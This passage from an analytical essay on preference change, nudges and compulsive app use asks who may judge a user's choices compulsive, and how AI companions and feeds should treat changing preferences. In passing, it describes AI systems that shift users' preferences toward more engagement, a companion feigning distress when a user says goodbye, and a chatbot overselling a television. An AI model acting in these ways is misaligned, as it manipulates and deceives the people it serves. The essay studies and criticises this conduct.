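where $B$ is the total influence allowed and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Suppose the isolated man's wish for human company would have stayed at 8 out of 10, but with the companion it goes 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 over five months. The gaps are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10. If $B$ is 12 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 3, the total is acceptable but the last month is not, so the companion would have had to change course.

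An assistant that helped a shy man raise his wish for company from 4 to 8 would exceed the same limit, because the gap measures how much someone has changed, not whether the change is good. The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, and they admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for a person whose preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction. Choosing a baseline requires a prior view about which changes are good.

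A 2024 framework by Micah Carroll and colleagues shows how widely AI researchers have already taken such views, often implicitly. In this framework, as Kanwal and Tran explain it, a system's actions can change the preferences by which someone will later judge it. Existing training methods differ in whether they favour the person's earlier or later judgment. The right-hand column applies this to the isolated man, who wanted to make friends when he signed up.

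| What the system learns from | Preferences that count most | What it would offer him |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of what he does or wants at the start | Early ones | Help with meeting people |
| Ratings he gives after using it | Later ones | More time with the companion |
| Engagement | Those of the moment | Whatever keeps him talking tonight |

Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, which allows a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences in the model. The rule could forbid helping the man to meet people, because the later man who is content alone might think it worse than doing nothing, and it could forbid nightly conversation because the man who signed up might think the same of that. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule would often recommend it.

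Still, a preference isn't suspect just because something caused it. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and people are often grateful to them. Elster's fable suggests testing a preference by making the missing option available. If the isolated man spends several pleasant evenings with people he likes and still prefers the companion, his preference is less likely to be an adjustment to loneliness, though he might have become less able to enjoy company by then.

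Edelman and colleagues propose looking at the reasons for a change in values. They say a change can be an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. The man might explain that he had wanted friends only because his family expected it. This explanation is better evidence than a rating, although a companion that talks to him every night could have suggested it.

### Who decides that a use is compulsive?

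Even if everyone agreed on what endorsement was, someone would still have to apply the idea to particular people. The economist Michael Woodford raises this problem about "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear while leaving all of them available. If nudges work, he asks, who decides which way to push, and on what grounds?

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler answer part of this. Somebody has to arrange the cafeteria counter, and if customers take whatever is prominent, the director can't just give them what they would have chosen anyway. A feed is in the same position, because some post has to come first. Even showing the newest posts first favours accounts that post often. So a platform can't avoid influencing its users, but this doesn't entitle it to decide which of them have a problem.

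The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguish persuading people with reasons from exploiting flaws in how they decide. They think exploiting these flaws reduces people's control over their own choices, even when it benefits them. If an app tells a user she has extended her limit on twenty of the last thirty nights and asks if she wants a stricter one, it gives her a reason to reconsider. Quietly removing the videos she tends to stay up for may have the same effect on her sleep, but she has no chance to disagree.

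A test for self-control problems can misjudge many people. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, 130 of whom lose a lot of time to self-control problems, about the same share as in the phone experiment. A test that classifies 80% of people correctly in both groups would flag 104 of the 130, but also 174 of the other 870, so almost two-thirds of the people it flagged would be flagged by mistake. This does little harm if the platform only offers them a time limit. If it cuts them off, it overrules the choices of the 174 people flagged by mistake in order to protect the other 104.

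Those who might run such a test also have a stake in the result. A company that earns money from viewing time has a reason to find few compulsive users, and a regulator that has promised to tackle addiction has a reason to find many. Users know more about their own lives than either, but Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which desires they act on, and a naive user doesn't recognize their own self-control problem.

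Helping someone who has asked for help is much easier to defend. If a man asks an app to lock him out at eleven, the app isn't imposing anyone else's idea of a good life on him. It gets harder at midnight, when he wants to get back in, but both wishes are still his. Children are a different case. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't mistaken about enjoying it, and the parent doesn't need to pretend that the child would agree to the limit. Likewise, a law that protects minors from endless feeds can rest on adults' judgment of what is good for them, and its supporters don't need to claim they know what every child endorses.

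### Do the repairs bring in norms from outside?

Edelman and colleagues argue that each attempt to repair preference data depends on a judgment that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

| Repair | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences people would have with full information | What counts as full information |
| Ignore choices that people make under suspect conditions | Which conditions are suspect |
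| Use people's preferences about their preferences | Why these should outrank the others |

Choosing which questions to ask also brings in a theory. Edelman and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many comparisons a researcher could ask someone to make. To find out whether a woman values integrity, the researcher might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, or between keeping a promise and giving in to pressure. Nobody would pick those questions without already having some idea of what integrity is.

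The argument is sound and agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate goals from lapses. But some of the norms it exposes impose more on people than others. If a platform ranks a smoker's wish to quit above his smoking, it adds the principle that such wishes matter more, but the wish itself is his. If it instead decides what he would want with full information, it may have to supply the wish too.

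Using choice data without repair also relies on a norm, that people should get more of whatever they chose. Bernheim explicitly states the corresponding premises of standard welfare economics, including that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being. He defends this premise partly on the ground that a person's life is their own. So relying on an outside norm is not, by itself, an objection to any particular repair.

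The remedy that Edelman and colleagues propose is what they call thick models of value, which restrict what may count as a value at all. They describe several kinds of restriction:

- A value must be part of living well, and not only a means to something else. This rules out "acquiring wealth".
- A value must come from real situations, for example because someone worked it out while facing a moral difficulty.
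- A value must pass a basic test of fitness, such as proving beneficial for different people at different times, as honesty tends to.
- A new value must improve on an old one, for instance by explaining when honesty should give way to tact.

The moral graph, which links values that people judge wiser than others, uses the last kind of restriction as well as the first.

These restrictions also bring in norms. A miser who loves his fortune for its own sake and never means to spend it doesn't treat money as a means, so his love of it counts as a value unless somebody decides that it can't be part of a good life. A requirement that values benefit many people in many settings would also disadvantage a widow whose evenings revolve around her late husband's model railway. Similarly, Frankfurt's willing addict might say that the drug is part of the life he wants, and a modeller who excludes his answer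 as an addiction has judged its content.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that a model of value has to take a stance, and they criticise economists for maintaining the "fiction that preferences are theory-neutral". They also say that their approach imposes no single vision of a flourishing life, and compare it to a grammar, which restricts how people build sentences but not what they say. The comparison makes the restrictions sound more neutral than they are, because a rule of grammar applies whatever a sentence is about, while a rule that admits love and responsibility but excludes fads and addictions depends on what a person cares about. Still, people can read these restrictions and argue with them, which they can't do with a hidden adjustment to preference data.

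Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it is unclear what aligning a system with someone's preferences means once those preferences change or conflict. They suggest that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Those people might agree, for example, that an AI companion must not feign distress when a user says goodbye. This rule would protect contented and compulsive users alike, so nobody would have to work out which users are which. But a rule like this can't determine how many hours of companionship to offer, because the right answer differs between people.

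### Choice as the default

Given these difficulties, there is a good case for following people's choices unless there is a specific reason not to. Part of the case, as Bernheim points out, is that people who are choosing weigh things up to select an option that benefits them, which is also what policy makers try to do on their behalf, whereas people who are taking a survey weigh things up to answer a question. Their answers also depend on how they understand the words.

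Self-reports may also be too flattering. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and a colleague, very few people rated their present happiness below 4 on a seven-point scale, but many gave such a rating for some earlier time. The researchers also asked one group how happy they would feel after a misfortune, and another how happy they would say they were. The second group gave higher figures, presumably because people know they are reluctant to admit sadness. If people are similarly reluctant to admit that they regret a habit, or eager to say that they disapprove of one, what they say they endorse is a weak reason to overrule what they do.

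Another advantage of choice is that people can change it without persuading anyone. A man who tires of cooking videos can skip them. But if a platform has concluded that he doesn't really value them, he has to find out and then persuade the platform that he does. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices vary with the setting may still want public officials to respect those choices.

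This defence of choice applies only to people who understand their options and select one. It gives little support for relying on a twelve-second view. It also doesn't justify counting clicks while ignoring the user who mutes a topic, sets a limit or closes her account, since those are choices too, and usually more deliberate ones. There is also reason to discount a choice if it rests on a false belief, as with the shoppers whose chatbot had oversold a television, or if the person has asked for restraint, particularly if she has repeated the request on ordinary days.

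A woman who deletes an app every Sunday and reinstalls it every Monday is a poor candidate for a permanent ban, because nobody knows which choice reflects her better judgment. The company that runs the app could ask her one Sunday whether she wants a day's delay the next time she tries to return. If she accepts, and keeps accepting after she has had to wait, the company has good reason to impose the delay. If she declines, it should let her back in.
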